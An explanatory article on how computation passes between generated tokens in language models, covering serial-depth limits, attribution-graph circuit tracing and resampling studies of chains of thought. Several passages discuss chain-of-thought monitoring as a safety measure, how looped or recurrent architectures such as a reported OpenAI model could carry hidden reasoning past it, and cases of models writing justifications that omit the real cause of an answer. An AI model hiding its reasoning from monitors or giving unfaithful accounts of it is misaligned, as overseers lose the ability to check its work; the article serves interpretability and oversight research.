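# Explaining what a language model computes across generated tokens

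## How a computation passes from one generated token to the next

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The network processes the text so far and gives a score to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Models built for reasoning often write thousands of tokens of working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer, so the computation that produces the answer takes thousands of runs.

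Interpretability research tries to explain what language models compute. Its most detailed methods cover a single run of the model, so they explain the choice of a single token. To explain a whole answer, or to find out whether a model was working towards something it had not yet written, researchers also need to know how one run influences the next and which earlier steps led to which later ones. They have borrowed methods from causal inference and time-series statistics to study this. Whether these methods work depends on a few unusual features of how models generate text.

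### One short answer, token by token

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" and replies "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7". In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) divides the process of producing such a reply into five operations: tokenise, compute, select, append and render. The last four repeat for every new token.

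Tokenising splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position in the text, and these vectors are called activations. The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. Each position has a key vector and a value vector. A later position compares its own query vector with the keys and takes in an average of the values, weighted towards positions whose keys match the query. The feed-forward part of the layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of this process, from the text so far to a set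 of scores.

After the question mark, the network might give "3" the highest score and "Ann" and "First" lower ones. Sampling turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token from them. (Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score.) Say the draw gives "3". The program appends it, the network runs again, and the next draw gives "×". Once the text reads "3 × 4 =", attention can bring information about the "3" and the "4" to the position of the equals sign, and the network gives "12" nearly all the probability.

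In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token changes nothing at the positions before it. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cache avoids redundant computation. For the final "7", the network computes one new column of activations, at the newest position, and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

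### Two routes forward

Something computed at an earlier position can reach that last "7" in two ways, with nearly opposite properties.

One way runs through the cache. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The keys and values that layer ℓ uses come from the output of the layer beneath it, so

```
h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ( h(ℓ−1, 1), ..., h(ℓ−1, t) )
```

Influence that travels this way can reach any later position in the text, but it can only move up through the layers, one per step. If the network computed the product at layer 20 on the equals sign, only layers 21 and above can use it at later positions.

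The other way runs through the sampled token:

```
x(t+1)    = sample( h(L, t), noise )
h(0, t+1) = embedding of x(t+1)
```

Each generated token depends on the output of the top layer, L. The token then re-enters the model at layer 1, so all L layers can process it. Once "12" is part of the text, the subtraction can start at layer 1.

Of the two routes, the cache can carry far more information than the token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a sample transformer with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Picking one token from that vocabulary conveys at most log₂ 151,936 bits, or about 17.2. If every attention head keeps its own keys and values, the cache holds 2 × 2,048 × 28 = 114,688 numbers for each position, or about 1.8 million bits at 16 bits per number. In practice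 the token carries far less than 17 bits, because when the scores make a token 99% certain, drawing it adds almost no information beyond the scores themselves.

The cached numbers contain no information that the tokens lack, though, because the network computed them from the tokens. They give later positions many intermediate results to use without recomputing them. The cache carries far more information than a generated token does, but only to the upper layers, while the token is available to every layer.

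### Why long serial computation has to pass through tokens

The number of layers, L, therefore limits how many sequential operations a model can do without sampling a token. Suppose a calculation needs m operations, each using the result of the one before and taking up a layer. A path through the cache alone can fit at most L of them, and each sampled token on the path allows another L, so the calculation must cross at least m/L − 1 sampled tokens. In a 28-layer network, a hundred sequential operations need at least three. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this limit: on tasks that need enough serial reasoning, the model must use its chain of thought as working memory, which a monitor can read.

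Layers are an imprecise unit of depth, since each contains many elementary operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, the length of the longest path from input to output when the network is broken into simple operations on one or two numbers. Adding n numbers, for instance, takes a tree of depth log₂ n. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path that passes through no interpretable intermediate step, and count sampled tokens as interpretable. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest version they analyzed to 11,662 for the largest. These bounds are large, and the argument does not imply that a single forward pass is simple.

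*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different set of elementary operations and puts the depth of a standard transformer at roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d the width of the vectors and S the length of the text. Doubling the width adds about four operations per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. More important for explaining long answers, a chain of thought has the same opaque depth as one forward pass at full context length, however many tokens it contains, because every token interrupts the path.

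Complexity theory leads to the same conclusion for inputs of growing length n. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that a transformer of fixed depth that writes no chain of thought can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain whose length grows like log n helps little, whereas one that grows in proportion to n adds real power on inherently sequential problems. Planning seems to be among the hard cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve the general planning problem for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions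 under uncertainty. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning inside one forward pass. It could still do a little, and the general problem is much harder than choosing a rhyme a few words ahead.

These results describe what some transformer could compute, but a trained one may have learned less. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) addresses trained models by bounding the accuracy that any transformer can reach without the content of its chain. If a model exceeds that bound by using its chain, no shallow computation could have produced the chain, even approximately, so the chain's tokens must build on one another. The proof does not assume that the chain is readable or that it accurately describes the model's reasoning.

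Generated tokens add serial depth, in the sense above, only when their content depends on what the network has computed. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports experiments in which models solved complex tasks after writing only dots in place of the reasoning. The survey describes this as extra computational depth, but the dots cannot add serial depth. They are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no result back to the lower layers, and the longest path is still L layers. The extra positions provide more room to compute in parallel.

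### Architectures that escape the limit

Some newer designs pass information from later layers back to earlier ones without turning it into text. COCONUT, a research system from Meta, feeds the network's final hidden vector back in at the bottom in place of a token, so a thousand such steps give a thousand times the opaque depth of one pass. Looped transformers run part of the stack several times before each token, which multiplies the depth of that part by the number of loops. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, the DeltaNet layers in the Chinese model Kimi K3 raise its depth only moderately. Reasoning in hidden vectors also has a computational advantage, because Xu and Sato show that it lets a model do all the operations at the same depth of a calculation at once, whereas a model reasoning in tokens has to do them one at a time.

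The issue became practical in September 2026. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

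The argument would still hold with a factor of two, if that factor applies to the whole generated text. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (MBaert, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how it might not. Suppose a looped model makes ten loops per token but has only five cache slots, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Loop 1 at the next token then reads the output of loop 6. Because a later loop's output feeds into an earlier loop, hidden depth can grow with every token written. Sheffield and colleagues agree that such cache sharing would make depth grow in proportion to the length of the text. OpenAI has not published Astra's cache layout. In MBaert's tests of long mental arithmetic with no written reasoning, Astra managed calculations roughly three to four times as long as the next best OpenAI model did. MBaert accepts that this result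 alone proves nothing, and found that some of Astra's success on the original tasks may have come from statistical shortcuts.

For ordinary transformers the two-route picture holds.

### Tokens as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer the most developed account of what reasoning tokens are, given that the computation depends on them in this way. They ask the reader to imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Such a person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else could follow, and would leave most of the mental work off the board. In their notation, with S for the token sequence, M for the model and ⊕ for adding to the end,

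```
S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M( S(k) )
```

and the sequence S is all that lasts from one cycle to the next. They conclude that the tokens are the state of a computation: what the next cycle needs in order to continue, which need not be a description of what earlier cycles did.

The analogy understates how much information the network can carry between tokens. Each forward pass either recomputes the activations at all earlier positions or reads them from the cache, and later positions can attend to them. In the analogy, the person would also get back their private notes from every previous interval at each reset, but could use notes from a late stage of thought only at a still later stage. An intermediate result, or a hidden plan if the model has one, can therefore stay unwritten for many tokens and still influence what follows.

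Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from combinatorics that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a function of all the earlier ones, so a program that computes them one by one, reading back its own output, needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42. But those five numbers don't explain how the program got 42, because they don't include the rule for computing the next one. The symbols also don't have to mean what they appear to mean. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, adding ten to every number it writes and subtracting ten from every number it reads, and it would work just as well.

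These are thought experiments about what is possible, and a trained language model may be nothing like the second program. There is good evidence that models use their own text as memory. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that attend to generated tokens to carry interim results forward, for example reading "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". There is also good evidence that the text leaves out part of the computation. In some experiments the survey covers, models changed their answers when the order of multiple-choice options changed, then wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the order. In others, models made a mistake in their written working and reached the right answer without writing a correction.

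However, models learn to write by predicting human text, which is a reason to expect them to use words in roughly the ordinary sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat tokens as interpretable partly for this reason, and Levy and colleagues accept that models may use words this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor. The plain meaning of a step is therefore a reasonable first guess at its role, but only an experiment can confirm it.

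### What the tokens fix and what chance adds

The formula for S implies that, with the weights fixed and nobody intervening, the tokens so far determine every activation at every layer and position. Any method for tracing influence across tokens has to be consistent with this. If two runs on the same prompt have different activations, it is because the sampler drew different tokens. Real hardware departs from this slightly, and Boman mentions number formats and parallel sums as details that matter for reproducing a run bit for bit. The determinism does not depend on the depth limit, since a looped transformer with no added noise is also a fixed function of its tokens.

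The words "nobody intervening" are needed because if an experimenter overwrites an activation and leaves the altered values in the cache, later activations depend on that edit as well as on the text.

All new randomness comes from sampling, then, and one can write the sampler so that its chance element stands apart from the network. Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token v in the vocabulary, draw an independent random number U(v) from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, add it to that token's logit, and take the token with the largest total:

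```
next token = argmax over v of [ logit(v) + U(v) ]
```

This method picks tokens with exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but it makes the next token a fixed function of the text, the model and a set of noise values. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how a program can store those values and replay them after the input changes.

### The causal graph of generation

Separating out the noise lets us draw generation as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A1 is all the activations computed in the first forward pass, U1 is the noise in the first draw, and T1 is the token drawn.

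```
prompt --> A1 -----> A2 -----> A3 ---> ...
           |       / |       / |
           v     /   v     /   v
           T1 --     T2 --     T3 ---> ... ---> answer
           ^         ^         ^
           U1        U2        U3
```

The horizontal arrows between activations are the cache route, and the diagonal arrows from a token up to the next pass are the token route. Each A also connects to every later A, but the drawing omits those arrows. The answer is the text of the last few tokens.

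An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and cuts the arrows that lead into it, leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. In the pens example, one could replace the "12" in "3 × 4 = 12" with "13". The total effect is how much the answer changes when the model regenerates everything after the edit. It might well write "13 − 5 = 8. Answer: 8". The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the later steps are held fixed, which here means keeping "12 − 5 = 7" as it was. If the answer stays at 7, the multiplication affects it only through the subtraction, and the subtraction is a mediator.

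A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like a cause of the other. Across many simple arithmetic puzzles, larger numbers in the prompt go with larger products in the working and larger final answers, and this would be true even if the model ignored the working when producing the answer. The model can probably do such simple arithmetic while reading the question, so the working and the answer might both come from that unwritten result. Even when the prompt is fixed, earlier generated tokens can be confounders. For example, a reply that happens to open with "Roughly" may be more likely to contain both a rounded intermediate figure and a rounded answer.

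The graph also has a convenient property. Given the text up to some point, only fresh noise decides which of the possible next tokens appears, and that noise affects nothing else. Each draw is in effect a small randomised experiment. For any step s that the model has some chance of writing next,

```
P( answer | text so far, next step = s ) = P( answer | text so far, do(next step = s) )
```

where "do" marks an intervention. Observation and experiment agree here, which they seldom do in economics or medicine. The equality gives total effects only, and it requires comparing replies that share the same text up to the step.

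### Three different questions

"Why did the model write that?" can mean several things, and the graph helps to separate them.

The question may be about one exact trace, the text of a particular chain of thought from its first token to the answer. That text depends partly on random noise in the sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) therefore treats the question as a counterfactual one, about how the same sentence would have come out if the model had been different and the noise the same. Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions separates counterfactuals from interventions. Usually nobody recorded the noise, so the method infers values that could have produced the observed text and reuses them. Researchers have built working versions for language models, but the results depend partly on a conventional choice about how noise determines each token. A sampler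 that compares a single random number with a list of cumulative probabilities produces the same distribution of text as the Gumbel version but different counterfactuals. No amount of output could show which is right; that would take the code and random seed of the actual sampler. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the Gumbel version also always raises the probability of the token observed in the original run, which biases its counterfactuals towards what actually happened.

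Researchers may instead ask how a step changes the range of possible continuations. They compare the probability of each final answer with and without the step, estimating both by regenerating the rest of the text many times so that the luck of a single run averages out. In the pens example, they might find that writing "13" moves most of the probability from 7 to 8. Boman proposes a related set of comparisons, between a direct answer and answers that follow the model's own trace, a correct trace, a slightly corrupted one and an irrelevant one of the same length, but has not yet reported results.

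Finally, the question may be about mechanism, specifically which activations, at which layers and positions, turned "12" and "5" into "7". Replaying the noise or regenerating the text cannot answer this, because many different internal computations would produce the same tokens with the same probabilities, as the Catalan programs show. Answering it requires measurements inside the forward pass. The most developed method for making them is the attribution graph, which maps how recognisable concepts inside one pass contribute to one next-token prediction.

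## What circuit tracing explains within one forward pass

Most nodes in an attribution graph are features, which are directions in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts. The edges show how much each node contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, sets out the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found signs that the model had chosen a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. The graphs include earlier positions in the text, so they can trace influence along the cache route, but not through sampled tokens.

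### Training a transcoder

The feed-forward part of each layer is made of units called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a map made of neurons is hard to read. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the feed-forward part's output from the same input, using units that are easier to interpret. Training penalizes the use of many units at once, which leads many of the units to respond to something specific. These units are the features in the graph.

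Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

```
a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )
ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ' ≤ ℓ of  W_dec(ℓ'→ℓ) · a(ℓ')
```

Here x(ℓ) is the vector entering the feed-forward part of layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's version of the output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true output, summed over layers, plus the penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

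Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1.

### Building the graph for one prompt

If researchers swap the transcoder into the network, its errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the swapped version gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to each earlier one), the normalisation factors (by which the network rescales its vectors), and the gap between the transcoder's output and the true output at every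 layer and position. The local replacement model treats the attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants and adds each gap back in as an "error node", so its activations on that prompt match the original's exactly.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the sums simple. Everything between one feature and the next is now addition and multiplication by constants, so the input to a feature is the sum of separate contributions. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

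```
A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ, from the source's layer to just below the target's, of
         dec(s,ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · enc(t)
```

where a_s is the source's activation, dec(s,ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, enc(t) is the direction the target reads, and J(ℓ) describes how the frozen attention heads and the connections between layers carry a vector from one place to the other. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the tokens in the text, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. Token nodes and error nodes have no incoming edges.

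A small example with invented numbers shows how the edges combine. Suppose the pens reply has reached "12 − 5 =" and the model is about to write "7". Feature F is active on "12" and represents that number. Feature G is active on the equals sign and represents subtractions that give 7. The third node is the logit of "7". The example omits the "5" for simplicity.

```
F → G          activation 2 × weight 2.0 = 4.0
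G → logit      activation 4 × weight 0.6 = 2.4
F → logit      activation 2 × weight 0.3 = 0.6
```

G receives 4.0, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 4.0. The logit receives 0.6 directly from F and 2.4 from G, for a total of 3.0.

To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, then

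```
influence = N + N² + N³ + ... = (I − N)⁻¹ − I
```

In the example, the logit gets a share of 0.2 from F and 0.8 from G. F is the only input to G, so F's total influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1. If an error node had supplied one of G's four units, F's influence would fall to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the error node would have the other 0.2. Because this ranking uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish nodes that promote the output from nodes that suppress it.

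Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so researchers then prune it. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Researchers then read the texts on which each remaining feature is active, label the feature, and group features that do the same job. In one case, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so researchers grouped them. Labelling and grouping depend on human judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that would reduce the labour.

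The graph is only a hypothesis, because the replacement model might reach the same activations by a different mechanism than the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and activated California ones, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

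These tests are weaker than they look because the experimenters hold the changed features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's influence scores and the measured effect of removing one feature on another. The local replacement model predicted the effects of a change quite well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

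### The rhyming couplet

In the method's best-known result, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This is an early result: the study dates from March 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the model, which dates from October 2024.

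The graph for "rabbit" had important features on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" fed features for words that rhyme with "it", which activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed features at the end of the line that promote that word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise instead, reaching the last word and only then looking for one that fitted both the rhyme and the sense.

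The researchers tested this account with several interventions. Suppressing the features for the candidate words, or injecting features for another word, changed the probabilities of the final word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected "green" at one position at a time, only the intervention at the line break had any effect. Since the words in between stayed the same, the influence must have travelled through the cache.

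They also tested whether the candidate word shaped the rest of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model choose a different link word that suited "habit". Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems and let the model rewrite the whole second line. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the features represented the animal as well as the word.

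The 70% figure measures how well the model writes towards a word that researchers inserted, not how often it picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned, and the method cannot distinguish these cases. The couplet is also a selected success, since the researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet is still good evidence that this model could prepare a word about seven words ahead and use it to choose the words before it. Researchers have since tested for the same thing in open-weight models.

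### Why the model attended where it did

Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they can show that information moved from an earlier position to a later one, but not why the later position attended there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show that the model picked out that token because it had followed "Aunt". This omission is more serious for multiple-choice questions. When the model answers "B" because it attended to option B, the graph leaves out how it identified B as the correct option.

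Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing part four months later. An attention score, before the scores of different positions compete, is a product of the vector at the attending position q and the vector at the attended position k. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

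```
score(q,k) = sum over features i, j of  a_i(q) · a_j(k) · ( v_iᵀ W_QK v_j )
             + terms for biases and reconstruction error
```

where v_i is the direction of feature i and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the attention head. The method lists the pairs that contribute most and also records how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads searched both for any name and for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers prevented those heads from matching the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on option B, and the researchers could change the answer by moving that feature to another option. They could not determine how the model computed the feature, because error nodes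 hid the inputs that came from earlier positions.

This removes much of the frozen-attention limit but introduces other problems. The number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break each layer's activations into features. Each edge then crosses only one layer, but the edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied. The method also explains each position's score separately, although a head's final attention to a position depends on how its score compares with those of other positions.

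*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with this competition directly. Its method, ACC++, starts with one head attending to one position and splits the head's input into signals from earlier parts of the network. It removes the most important signals one by one, recalculating the actual attention weight each time, until that weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals explain the attention, and the procedure repeats for the heads that sent them. ACC++ needs a single forward pass and no transcoder. Avoiding the transcoder saves considerable computing time, since Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

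These graphs have no reconstruction error because they don't use a replacement model. However, their nodes are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and only some of the signals between them have a clear meaning. Automatically written descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) also works on the original network, and traces credit backwards through attention's queries, keys and values. The paper tests models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model has to name the person mentioned only once.

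Another approach extends the replacement model to attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs in which OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has replaced the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B with sparse units. These units appear in the graph beside the transcoder features, along with the feature pairs that made each unit attend where it did. One kind of graph can then cover attention too, but the replacement adds another approximation. Kamath and colleagues had tried a related replacement and found that its errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

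Researchers can also retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that retraining GPT-2 this way reduced the number of position pairs needed to account for 90% of the attention effects behind a graph's edges by a factor of 16.1. But the explanation then applies to the retrained model, and investigators usually want to understand the one already in use.

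### What the features leave out

Error nodes show how much the transcoder misses at each point but not what it misses, and they can dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out where the refusal came from.

Better transcoders have reduced this limit but not removed it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total number of active features per token and lets the transcoder divide them among the layers. On Qwen3-8B, this left 27.07% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs unexplained, compared with 32.17% for the older training recipe. On average, error nodes supplied 10% of the input to an important node. These contributions add up along a path, so only 62% of the influence on the prediction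 ran from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features, and the other 38% started at error nodes.

Making transcoders larger reduces the unexplained share slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of features cut it by about 11% of its value. If that trend held well beyond the range they tested, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many features. Long reasoning may be even harder to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers have mostly measured accuracy on short texts, and that accuracy is lower for complex reasoning and arithmetic than for recalling facts.

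Even a transcoder that reconstructs the model's output perfectly can compute it in a different way from the model. The Copenhagen example shows how this could happen. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph hid this exchange. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, which earlier work had already explained. The transcoder found features that favour larger numbers. The neurons in the earlier analysis raised or lowered their cut-off to match the starting year, but some of the most influential transcoder features did not.

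The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive, but a standard graph omits them.

### One token at a time, with the earlier text given

Explaining a long answer would take thousands of graphs, one for each token. The graphs also grow with the text. With 235 active features per position, the graph for the last token of a 2,000-token answer would start from about 470,000 features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing selected tokens in a chain of thought and combining the results into one graph per sentence. However, combining the graphs does not explain how one sentence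 led to the next.

The graph is limited because it treats every earlier token as an input, whether the user or the model wrote it. In the pens example, the graph for "7" may show that the "12" contributed strongly, but it has no edge leading into the "12" from the computation that produced it, and it doesn't show that sampling might have drawn another token there. It also can't show what would have followed a "13", because the new text would need a new graph, with its own attention patterns and error nodes. Methods that explain attention or shrink the error nodes don't remove this limit, because they also start from a fixed text. Removing it requires following a circuit's effects through the sampled tokens, which a few researchers have begun to attempt.

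The same limit applies to the couplet study. In the graph for "rabbit", the words "His hunger was like a starving" are fixed inputs, so the graph shows only the direct effect of the line break on the last word. But the features on the line break had also helped to choose "like", and the words "like a starving" themselves make "rabbit" more likely. The graph for "rabbit" leaves out this indirect influence, which passed through the generated text. Lindsey and colleagues needed a second graph to see the effect on "like". To measure the effect on the whole line, they changed the features at the line break and had the model write the line again.

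## Measuring a step's total effect by regenerating what follows

The couplet study measured a total effect by having the model write the line again, so that every later word could change in response to the intervention. Researchers can also regenerate what follows after changing the text instead of the activations. This requires only the ability to sample from the model, and it works on chains of thought thousands of tokens long. The basic operation is resampling, in which researchers cut a trace at a chosen point, generate from there many continuations, called rollouts, and count how many reach each outcome.

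### From one trace to two sets of rollouts

The researcher has to choose what counts as a step and which outcome to measure. Single tokens are often too small to mean much, and a paragraph may mix several ideas. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences, which often match the steps of an argument. A step can also be a feature of the text, such as any remark that a job candidate is overqualified, however the model words it. The outcome can be the final answer, an agent's action, or whether a certain sentence appears later.

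Suppose the step is sentence 5 of a trace. In one set of rollouts, the model continues from the end of sentence 5, so every rollout contains it. In the other set, the model continues from the end of sentence 4, so it writes a new sentence 5 and everything after it. Some of the new sentences just reword the original. Bogdan and colleagues discard those rollouts because they are of little use for measuring what the original sentence contributes. To identify them, they use a small network to turn each sentence into a vector, then compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8.

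This is a fair experiment, because chance alone decides which of the possible sentences comes next, and the filter depends only on that one sentence. Bogdan and colleagues then compare the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and call the result counterfactual importance:

```
importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(answer | S_i replaced by a different sentence)
                        || p(answer | S_i kept) ]

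D_KL[ P || Q ] = sum over answers a of  P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )
```

Suppose the model is right in 70% of the rollouts that keep a sentence and 50% of those that replace it, and all wrong answers count as one outcome. The importance is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt. It is also infinite if some answer appears only in the rollouts without the sentence. The calculation therefore needs a rule for zero counts, such as adding a small constant to each count.

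Measuring a sentence's effect on a later sentence is harder, because step numbers do not line up across rollouts. What the model wrote as sentence 16 of the original trace may be sentence 30 of one rollout and missing from another. Bogdan and colleagues therefore match by content. In each rollout they find the sentence most similar to the target, wherever it occurs, and count the target as present if the similarity is at least 0.8. The effect is a difference between two rates:

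```
effect(S_i → target) = P( target appears | S_i kept )
                     − P( target appears | S_i replaced by a different sentence )
```

One of their problems concerns the number of 4s and 8s in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A planning sentence about counting the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Effects can also be negative. Adding up all the 4s lowered by 0.22 the probability that the model would write a particular later sentence about rechecking them.

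### Planning sentences and forced answers

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They took ten competition mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each, and generated 100 rollouts from the start of every sentence. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time. This variation is necessary because no sentence can score above zero if the answer is always the same.

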